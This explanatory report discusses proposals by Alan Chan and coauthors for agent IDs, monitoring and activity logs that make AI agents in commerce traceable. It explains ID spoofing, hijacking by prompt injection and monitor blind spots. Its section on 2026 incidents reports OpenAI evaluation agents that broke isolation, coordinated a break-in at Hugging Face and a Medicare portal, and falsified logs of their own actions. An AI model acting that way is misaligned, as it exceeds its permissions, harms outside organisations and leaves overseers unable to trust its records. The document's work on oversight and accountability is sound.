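# Agent IDs, monitoring and activity logs: Alan Chan and coauthors' proposals for making AI agents in commerce traceable

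## Why is it hard to tell who is behind an AI agent's transaction?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world, for example by placing orders, with little human supervision. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. The legal scholar Noam Kolt describes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) how Operator types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person would, and can order groceries or book flights. People who deal with such an agent may not know whose it is, or even that it is an agent. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had published two papers on this problem before Operator's release. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) examines three ways to find out, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, June 2024) develops one of them in more detail.

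### One purchase and the parties to it

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an example of how everyone involved in an agent's mistake can blame the others. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that ran the agent could have required the user's approval before any purchase. The airline could have insisted on a human's consent, and the user could have chosen not to let the agent do the shopping.

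The user is the person or group that gives the agent its instructions. The developer builds the system, and there may be more than one, since one company can train the model while another writes the software that lets it plan and use tools. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system and serves it to users. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. A service provider operates the shop, bank, platform or tool that the agent uses, and a counterparty is any person, company or agent on the other side of an interaction with the agent. An airline that sells through its own website is both a service provider and a counterparty. On an online marketplace, the platform is the service provider and the seller is a counterparty.

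Some agents are self-run, meaning that users run them on their own or rented computers, so they have no deployer. This matters because a deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of an agent, while a service provider sees only the requests that reach its own site.

It can also be hard to tell which instance of an AI system made a purchase. An instance is one running copy of a system, with its own user and history of interaction; a chat session is a fair approximation. "ChatGPT bought the ticket" doesn't identify the instance, just as "a Boeing 747 had an engine fault" doesn't identify the plane. Aircraft carry tail numbers so that airlines can tell them apart. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users told them different things, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned.

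Software is easy to copy, so what counts as one instance needs a careful definition. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, Chan and colleagues count two instances with a shared history. If a program merges two people's instances into one that can draw on both histories, the result is a third instance, since the first two can keep running. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless the instances interact or affect something shared, such as a bank account. That exception will come up often in commerce, where two instances with access to the same account can together empty it even though neither has overspent.

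An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. An agent booking a holiday might start one for the flights and another for the hotel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with one another, therefore recommends a separate identifier for each instance, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart.

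### What a shop can see

A shop or an investigator would want to know "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation", in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Someone buying from an airline's website can already check whose site it is, because the web uses digital signatures and certificates. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody altered it. The sender has a pair of linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may see. Software computes the signature from the message and the private key. The recipient's software checks the signature against the message and the public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the message or signed it with a different key. The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is.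 For websites, organisations called certificate authorities verify the site's owner and issue a certificate that ties the site's name to its key. The buyer's browser checks the certificate before it sets up a secure connection, so the buyer can be fairly sure of having reached the airline. The airline ordinarily gets no certificate from the buyer's software and has to rely on weaker clues about who is buying.

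A shop can look for clues in an agent's API token, a string that a program sends with its requests to show that it has permission to use a service. But a token usually identifies a user or a device, and only at the service that issued it. If an agent starts sending malformed orders, the shop can revoke the token, but the agent can move to another shop, and the two shops have no shared identifier to show that they dealt with the same agent. Costs are also hard to trace. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, one request can set off a chain of agents that use several companies' models, and the costs are then attributed to API keys rather than to the agents or people who authorised the work.

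User accounts let a business tell its customers apart, but not the several agents that one customer may use. If a customer has five agents, an airline can find the right account and still not know which agent bought the ticket.

An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, can change, and many people can share one. A service that blocks an address also does not keep the agent off other services. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which agents make scam phone calls, and they concede that police could still ask internet providers to trace the addresses, perhaps with a warrant. On their conservative reading, an ID would only save time in that case.

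Anyone can copy the name an agent gives for itself. In a hypothetical from *How to Count AIs* (2026), the logs of a network intrusion show a visitor named "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Anthropic, which makes Claude, probably did not order the intrusion. Some user either ordered it or caused it by mistake, and the name does not identify that user.

A legitimate company can also choose not to identify its agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions, but the customer's own browser exchanges messages with Amazon. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the line of text that identifies a browser or program to a website) that would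 have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On August 4 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the injunction. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court reasoned that the statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, and that on these facts the customer was that person and the agent was a tool.

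The court's holding was narrow. It did not decide how it would treat an agent whose developer's servers contact the shop directly, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service by contract. In September the court let the ruling stand, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then went back to court and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling is about who accessed a computer under one statute, and it does not give a shop a way to tell whether a person or an agent filled an order's basket.

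The records needed to identify who is behind an agent often exist, but different organizations hold them. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected service has records of the agent's actions, the accounts it used and its network traffic, while the company that hosts the model has detailed logs tied to a paying account. Neither has an efficient way to match its records to the other's. In 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation, but the source of the attack became known only when the two investigations were connected.

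Chocron and colleagues point out that human attackers are also hard to identify, and that investigators can use platform records, payment trails and legal process to find out who is responsible. They worry about volume, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations and one operator can run many agents at once. That seems the right argument for new measures. Tracing an agent is possible today, but it is slow, and hardly anyone would bother for a mistaken order of ordinary size. Even a successful trace can end at the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a straw principal, a real and identifiable legal person who is not the party responsible.

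### Why it matters: five risks

In January 2024, Chan and colleagues argued that managing AI agents requires visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom the agents are used. They linked visibility to five risks, all of which grow when an agent can take many consequential steps before a human notices.

Malicious use is the most obvious case. An agent can run a whole scheme that used to take a skilled person's time. In the scam calls above, one user's agent starts many sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each sub-agent makes its own calls.

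Overreliance is a less dramatic risk. People may hand financial or legal work to agents because hiring a human has become slower and more expensive, and then lack the expertise to notice the agent's mistakes. A company may be unable to switch its agent off without falling behind competitors. In a plain-language summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan writes that if enough of the financial system's transactions come to depend on agents, some agents may become too essential to shut off, as some banks are too big to fail.

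Other harms are delayed and diffuse. The January paper gives the example of an agent whose ongoing job is to find and hire the people who will contribute most to a company in the long run. It screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decisions and later assesses the people it hired. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and might show up only in a comparison of many companies. Agents might also subtly favour their developers, as large platforms have favoured their own products. If a shopping agent did this only slightly, it would cost each buyer too little to provoke a complaint.

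Interactions among many agents are another risk. Automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and AI agents could do the same. Purchasing agents that share an underlying model may also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one could fool them all. The fifth risk is sub-agents, agents that another agent starts. Each is another point of failure, and a user who wants to stop a run of bad orders may have to stop every agent that the first one started. In 2024, Chan and his coauthors knew of no way to tell when one agent had created another.

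Knowing who is behind an agent helps much more in some of these cases than in others. The remedy for the scam caller is mostly to find the person responsible. A crash among trading agents, however, may have no culprit, and a regulator would learn more from the combined activity of many agents than from any one user's name.

### What the two papers propose

The January paper assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring (automated checks that can flag or stop an agent's actions as they happen) and activity logs (stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation). Chan and colleagues describe versions of each measure that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. They write that they are not "advocating for immediate implementation" and that more study is needed first, both of the measures and of ways to limit the harm they could cause.

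The June paper develops the identifier into an agent ID, a record that holds an identifier for one agent instance and information about that instance. Chan and coauthors acknowledge that the idea was not entirely new. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues had suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user and others who could answer for it. They hoped to deter harms that nobody could prevent in advance, since users might hold back if the harm could be traced to them. To limit surveillance, they wanted identification to stay optional in many circumstances, but they thought that third parties could demand it before interactions that involve private data or money.

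Chan and colleagues recommended "limited experimentation" with IDs in June. Deployers could try them out, and services through which agents move money could cap the number of requests from agents that present no ID, while still letting those agents in. Chan and colleagues also discuss laws that governments could adopt to require IDs, for instance for large financial transactions, but they doubt that a universal requirement is warranted.

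Neither paper is specifically about commerce. The June paper lists financial transactions, along with contact with real people, as the settings where IDs seem most warranted, and the January paper also covers hiring, public services and scientific laboratories. The proposed monitoring would cover what AI agents do, not every purchase in an economy, and Chan suggests that it might be limited to high-stakes domains such as finance and law.

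## How would an agent ID link a purchase to a responsible person?

In the design that Chan and colleagues published in June 2024, an agent ID contains an identifier for an instance of an AI system, along with attributes, which are any details that someone dealing with the instance might want. The suggested identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Instances of the same system share the first part, but each has its own second part. If the deployer swaps the underlying model, the system identifier should change too, since ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

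The ID would link a purchase to a deployer, and the deployer's records would link it to a user's account, so the ID need not contain the user's name. In 2025, Chan and others took up the separate problems of whether the account belongs to a real, identifiable person and whether that person permitted the purchase.

### What an ID contains and who sees it

Attributes can describe an instance's past incidents, test results, memory and instructions, or relationships to other instances. An ID can include this information or link to it. The information can also be more or less specific. For example, an airline might look up past incidents involving this instance, this user, or any version of the system.

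For a first trial, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent ID include a system card (a developer's description of the system and its safety testing), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the IDs of related instances. If future agents run for long periods, deployers could add each instance's own incident history.

A shop would receive the ID along with the agent's request, and a bank that carries out an agent's payment should pass the ID on to the payee. Auditors and regulators could get it later from the shop's records. If an ID includes the user's identity, perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it. Access to an agent's instructions is harder to decide, because the shop should not see any private information they contain but would want to know if they include a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

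Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay available after the instance stops running. For purchases, the ID has to outlast the chat, because a buyer may not notice a wrong charge until the next card statement.

### When an agent gets a new ID

Deployers would need rules for when to issue a new ID. Chan and colleagues suggest these:

| What the user does | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
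| Opens a new chat | Issues a new ID |
| Reloads a saved chat | Keeps the old ID, because earlier incidents and context still matter |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, linked to the original |
| Combines several instances into one | Issues a new ID for the composite, linked to the IDs of its parts |
| Fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) | Issues a new system identifier, linked to the old one |

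The links matter most for sub-agents. When one instance (the ancestor) starts another (the descendant), each one's ID links to the other's. In the scam-call case, the telephone company would store each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. Police could then trace any one call to the agent that started all the sub-agents, and from there to its deployer and user.

But the links are easy to avoid. A user can copy one chat into a new one by hand, and the deployer's software will treat the two as unrelated. A user can also write a program that combines the outputs of two hosted agents, and the deployer would not see that a new agent exists. Deployers could look for similar inputs across a user's chats, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive measures may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains. So the links would probably help more with accidents than with people trying to hide.

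### How a shop would check an ID

Suppose a deployer creates an ID and an airline receives it. Before the airline can rely on it, four conditions have to hold:

1. The ID is the same one that the deployer created.
2. The deployer named as its author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the agent that is placing the order.
4. The airline trusts the deployer.

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks, including tampering and ID spoofing. In tampering, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the airline. The encrypted connections that websites already use protect against this. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that the deployer wrote it. The deployer can prevent this by signing its IDs and having a trusted third party vouch for its public key.

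In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. The deployer's signature on the ID is still valid, so another mechanism has to link the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content. For a purchase, the deployer could sign the order and the ID together, so that the signature would not be valid if someone copied the ID to a different order.

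None of this guarantees that the ID's contents are accurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID that linked to that card would have passed every check and still misled the reader. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to catch such errors, but they leave it to other work to determine whether the deployer should be trusted.

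### Tracing a disputed charge

Here is an invented example. Dana asks an assistant hosted by a company called Alder to arrange a trip. The assistant starts a flight-booking sub-agent hosted by another company, Birch, and the sub-agent buys a $900 plane ticket. The cardholder disputes the charge. The two IDs look like this:

| Field | Sub-agent that bought the ticket | Agent that started it |
|---|---|---|
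| Identifier | `birch-flights-2:c91e` | `alder-assistant-5:7f3a` |
| Deployer and signer | Birch | Alder |
| Started | 3 March, 14:07 | 3 March, 14:02 |
| System card | Link | Link |
| Incident database | Link | Link |
| Ancestor | `alder-assistant-5:7f3a` | None |
| Descendant | None | `birch-flights-2:c91e` |

The trace would go as follows:

1. The airline finds `birch-flights-2:c91e` in its booking record and checks Birch's signature.
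2. The ancestor link leads to `alder-assistant-5:7f3a`, and the airline checks Alder's signature on that ID.
3. The airline, or the police, sends that identifier to Alder.
4. **This step needs the deployer's private records.** Alder looks up `7f3a` in an internal database that matches instances to user accounts. Nobody outside Alder can do this, and Alder may ask for a warrant first.
5. The account is Dana's.

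The airline already knew the passenger's name, but the passenger may not be the person whose agent placed the order. If Dana is the cardholder, the dispute is now about whether Dana permitted the purchase. If not, Dana may have used someone else's card. If "Dana" is a false name, it may be impossible to trace the purchase any further. The trace also depends on whether Alder's agent passed its ID to Birch when it started the sub-agent.

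An ID can be useful even if nobody learns the user's name. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products on many sites, then malfunctions and starts spamming forums and sending malformed requests. Each site reports the same ID to the deployer. The repeated reports prompt the deployer to investigate, and it can then shut the agent down and notify the user. This fails if the deployer ignores the reports. In the 2024 podcast interview *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan told Filan that IDs could start without any user information and include more if evidence of harm grew. He was warier of a switch that let an outside party shut down any agent by its ID, because it would be hard to remove and a government might misuse it.

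### Identity binding and certificates

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding to deal with false names. Someone checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations.

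More than one party may have to answer for an agent. If an employee's agent makes a bad purchase, the manager who reviewed it and the employer may share responsibility, and an insurer may have agreed to cover the loss. Banks already check their customers' identities, and that check would cover many purchases. But some online services know their users only by pseudonyms, and two agents that deal directly with each other have no equivalent of a customer login. It is also unclear which actions to link to an identity. Linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, and Chan and coauthors ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For commerce, a completed order seems like the natural unit.

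Chan and Wei's paper also proposes certificates, which are checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user gave it. An auditor could certify that an agent's history contains no prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or message to hijack an agent. Such a certificate can go out of date as soon as the agent reads another page.

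Certificates are only useful if the certifier does its job. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from Benjamin Edelman that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. They give this as an example of adverse selection. The sites that most needed to look trustworthy were presumably the most eager to get certified. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and transparency about how they work. Without these measures, a shop might be better off ignoring the certificates in an agent's ID.

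### What the user permitted

With an ID, the airline could have known whose agent was buying the plane ticket to Japan, but not that the user had asked only for baking supplies for a cheesecake. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan coauthored, adds proof of what the user permitted. Its scheme extends OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for logging in to one site with an account from another.

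The user first logs in with an account provider such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user. The user then registers the agent, which gets its own token with the kind of information found in an agent ID. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A shop can check that all three are consistent. A delegation token that covered only groceries would have given the airline a reason to refuse the sale.

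South and colleagues also discuss how to enforce a budget. It is safer for the booking service to store the user's credit card and enforce the limit itself than for the user to give the agent the card number and tell it not to overspend. The second approach relies on the agent to obey and to resist attackers. Users would still write their instructions in ordinary language, and a language model would translate them into precise rules for the user to approve. But users can miss translation errors, and people who get too many approval requests start to click "yes" without reading.

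Budgets are harder to enforce when several sub-agents can draw on the same limit. A protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) checks the total limit at every transaction, reserves the amount, and only then issues a single-use credential. Withdrawing permission is also more complicated when several agents share one sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent accessible as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

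Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by a deal that their human agent made without permission, if the other side reasonably believed the agent had it. South and colleagues hope that checkable delegation will reduce the need to rely on appearances, though they say it is uncertain how the doctrine will apply to AI agents. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot told a customer, and lost. A delegation token would be good evidence in a dispute like Dana's, but a court might still make Dana pay for a purchase outside the token's terms.

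### Where the chain breaks

In *AI Identity* (April 2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources on identity for AI agents and found that the common standards handle one step of delegation well. They work less well when an agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third. At the third or fourth step, no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised which agent to take the final action. Each step is supposed to narrow the permissions, but services had no shared vocabulary for comparing them, so software could not reliably detect when an agent in the middle of the chain had widened them. One draft standard for agent authentication still had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis.

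*AI Identity* lists four other gaps. Nobody can verify an agent's intent, credentials do not prove that an agent is unique or under its owner's control, organisations do not monitor many of the agents they run, and nobody has measured what these checks would cost at scale. Practice was also well behind the proposals. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% used shared API keys for them.

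Hijacking seems to be the most serious problem for purchases. An attacker who takes over an agent through prompt injection doesn't need to steal its credentials, because the agent keeps presenting them while it works for the attacker. If this had happened to Dana's agent, every step of the trace would have been correct even though Dana didn't want the ticket. Someone would need a record of what the agent had read to discover the hijacking.

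In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to address stolen credentials. An ordinary digital signature shows that someone has the right key, but not which program is running, so they make the agent's code part of its identity. Their ID combines a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a fingerprint of the agent's settings, an identifier for the user and a readable name. A public blockchain stores the link between the agent and its user, who must first pass an identity check.

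When the agent deals with a shop, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof covers the user's face, the agent's settings and each step that the registered code ran. For the face check, software turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers, *c*, and compares it with a stored list, *s*:

(*c* · *s*) / (‖*c*‖ ‖*s*‖) ≥ τ

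The left side is close to 1 when the two lists are nearly proportional, and τ is the threshold for a match. A thief who has only the signing key can't pass, but one who also copied the stored list might be able to submit it as the new scan, because the formula doesn't verify that *c* came from a live camera.

On an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, each proof took about 15 to 40 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. The proofs for a three-turn conversation, including the initial checks, took about 2 minutes and 43 seconds. That delay might be fine for buying a laptop, the paper's example, but not for comparing prices on fifty sites. The method also can't rule out hijacking. The agent's code calls a language model on another company's server, and the proof shows only that the answer came from that server and that the code processed it correctly. If a prompt injection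 misled the model into making a purchase the user didn't want, the shop would still receive a valid proof.

### Lent, stolen and forged IDs

People could lend their IDs to someone whom a shop has banned. Chan and colleagues think users may hesitate to do this because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. That risk deters only people whose IDs have a reputation to lose, and an ID from a new chat has none. A user could also buy something with a genuine ID and give the item to the banned person, like an adult who buys alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues concede that this would be hard to track or prevent.

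IDs could also help attackers choose targets. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an ID's activity could show which agents are worth attacking and which services they use most. An attacker could then plant prompt injections on those services to make the agents transfer money. Changing IDs often would make such profiles harder to build, but it would also erase the incident history that makes an ID useful to a shop.

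The worst case is a forged or stolen ID that incriminates someone innocent. If an attacker's agent passes as Dana's, the trace leads to Dana, who may have neither the money nor the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, and that anyone who can see a compromised ID should also be able to see that it is compromised. Before anyone holds Dana responsible for the $900, Alder should check who logged in to the account, and the airline should check who was due to fly.

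## What would monitoring and logs reveal, and about whom?

An ID can link a $900 charge to Dana's account, but it can't stop the purchase or show why the agent made it. Of the other two measures in the January 2024 paper, real-time monitoring might block the purchase, and activity logs might help explain it.

### What a monitor can flag

Either a deployer or a service provider can run a monitor, but a deployer's monitor can cover far more of the agent's activity. Chan and colleagues expect software to do the checking because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to keep up with.

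Breaches of clear rules, such as leaking private data or exceeding a usage cap, are the easiest to catch. A monitor can also flag signs that an agent has a lot of influence, such as a very large transaction or an unusual number of sub-agents. These signs may be harmless, but a mistake by such an agent would do more damage.

Some problems can be detected only by looking at several agents together. Chan and colleagues suggest treating correlated price movements as a warning sign that competing sellers' pricing agents may be colluding. The sign is weak on its own, since air fares also rise together when fuel gets more expensive.

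When the monitor flags something, the deployer can pause the agent until the user explicitly approves the action, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. A pause would have prevented the purchase of the plane ticket to Japan, but it won't stop a user who is committing fraud, because that user will approve the action. Users could also ask for a human to review a decision to block their agent.

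A monitor can check activity as it happens without storing a log, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message on arrival without keeping anyone's chat history. This matters to businesses that don't want a deployer to store their trade secrets. By 2024 some cloud providers offered these businesses language models with live abuse checks and no logging, although Google's "no-logging" terms still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours.

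But a monitor without a log has to detect a problem as it happens. If a shopping agent slightly favours its developer's products, no single purchase looks wrong. Someone would have to compare thousands of purchases to find the bias, and the monitor would not have recorded them.

### Forty purchases of $900

In another invented example, a thief has 40 stolen card numbers, all from the same bank. The thief's agent, which Alder hosts, starts 40 sub-agents, and each uses a different card to buy a $900 phone. They place five orders at each of eight shops. The orders total $36,000, and every company involved flags spending above $10,000.

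| Who is looking | Without shared identifiers | With shared identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Five customers who each spent $900 | Five orders from one agent's sub-agents, $4,500 in total |
| The bank | Forty cardholders who each spent $900 | Forty payments from one agent's sub-agents, $36,000 in total |
| The deployer, Alder | Forty sub-agents of one user's agent, $36,000 in total | The same, plus any reports from the shops and the bank about that agent's ID |

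A rule that checks one purchase at a time misses the scheme everywhere, even at Alder. The monitor has to keep a running total of spending by linked agents, though it still doesn't need to store what the agents read or wrote. With a running total, Alder can catch the scheme without any shared identifiers. The identifiers help the bank most, if the shops pass them on with the payments.

A company that bought 40 phones for its staff on 40 company cards would set off the same alarm, so somebody has to ask whether the purchases are legitimate. It matters whether Alder or the bank does this, because Alder would be asking the thief, while the bank would be asking the cardholders.

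Now suppose the thief opens accounts with four deployers, runs ten agents at each, and gives each group cards from a different bank. Each deployer and each bank would see only $9,000 in purchases, and no record would connect the agents' IDs to one another. Someone who combined all the records might still notice that 40 identical phones were going to one address.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan discusses what he calls federated monitoring. Companies would pool anonymised data about their agents' behaviour and look for signs of large-scale failures, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council does for financial risks. In his example, several businesses manage their inventory with agents from the same AI company, and an attacker hijacks all the agents by hiding an instruction on a supplier's website. Each business might notice one strange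 order, but the pooled data could show the same order at all of them. Pooling might help less with the phone thief, because anonymising the data could remove the delivery address.

Chan also describes circuit breakers, which would temporarily restrict agents' actions in an emergency. For example, a stock exchange could suspend trading by agents, much as exchanges already halt trading when prices move too sharply.

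Companies have good reason to build spending limits, since customers want agents they can control. Chan expects weaker incentives for pooled monitoring and circuit breakers, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on market stability. In finance, US regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and the oversight council was created after the 2008 crisis. Even so, Chan thinks governments should for now watch for gaps rather than step in.

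### What a log contains and how long it lasts

A log can be anything from occasional summaries to a complete record of every input and output. A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator, but it costs more to store and analyse and exposes more about the user. The deployer's log is better for working out how a tool affected the agent, and the service provider's for how the agent affected the service. In Dana's case, the airline would have the booking requests, while Birch, which hosted the booking agent, would have the web pages that agent read beforehand.

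Some harms are discovered only after an agent has stopped running. The user may also have started a new agent with the same instructions and memory, in which case an investigator should read the two logs as one history. Chan and colleagues therefore think logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent stops.

Actual retention periods can be short. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Someone who checks a card statement once a month could dispute a charge after the 30-day records had been deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things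 from a user's account, even before anyone reports a problem.

### What an investigator needs to know

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (how developers built and trained the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting). They use the term "cognitive errors" without assuming that agents think like people.

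Suppose Dana had asked only for a comparison of fares. Here are some ways the agent could have ended up buying a ticket:

| Possible cause | Type | Record that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A web page contained a hidden instruction to buy | Contextual | The text of the pages the agent read |
| The agent treated "find a flight" as "book a flight" | Cognitive | Dana's request, and the agent's reasoning and actions |
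| An update removed the approval step before purchases | System | The deployer's list of recent changes |

An incident with a shopping agent could have more than one cause, so an investigator would want to know what was in the cart before and after the incident, how the agent got access to the account, and which version of the model was running. The written reasoning that many models produce before they act is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision. Because this information can be sensitive, Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs and that deployers keep the full versions for investigators who ask.

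*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that current logging tools usually record individual actions well, with their inputs and results. The tools are less consistent in recording how one agent's work connects to another's, why an agent acted, and what it had permission to do, any of which could affect the outcome of Dana's dispute.

Most of the tools run inside the agent's own software. A smaller group records traffic from outside, such as at a gateway between the agent and a shop, and only a few do both. Later analysis can't reliably restore what a log leaves out. If an agent's reasoning is missing, for example, software can only guess at it from the agent's inputs and outputs.

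Wang and colleagues point out that a log can suggest a cause without proving it. A stronger test is to change the suspected factor and run the agent again. An investigator could delete the hidden instruction and see, over several runs, whether the agent still buys the ticket. These runs require a realistic copy of the airline's site to avoid buying real tickets.

### Two break-ins in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and into an Australian government website in June. Neither case involved shopping, but both are good tests of monitoring and logs because OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so no outside company could have had a fuller view of what they did.

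Real-time monitoring did badly during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it was over, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. There was plenty of activity to flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI.

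The investigators relied mainly on two sources supplied by OpenAI, a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI first shared about 285 transcripts, then provided a much larger set after METR pointed out that the data was incomplete. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

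The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they are a good reason to store logs where agents can't alter them, and a reason to want a second set of records from the other party. Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs.

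The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and it expects that they made mistakes nobody caught. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR said the report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions. This much work isn't practical for a dispute over a $900 ticket, so ordinary disputes will need logs that are much easier to search.

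In the Australian case, stored records did help, but slowly. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, from documents that the government released:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
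|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), but an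 ordinary cardholder has no power to summon a company's executives.

### Do the people harmed find out?

A deployer can keep excellent logs without telling anyone what is in them. When a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in 2026, the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story, as Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune*. In the stolen-card example, Alder may know about all 40 purchases, while each cardholder sees one strange charge and doesn't know about the other 39 victims.

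Ezell and colleagues write that developers have little incentive to share what they find, and that there is no adequate way to turn private investigations into public accountability. They suggest releasing some incident data or publishing regular reports on trends. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the victims may still not be told.

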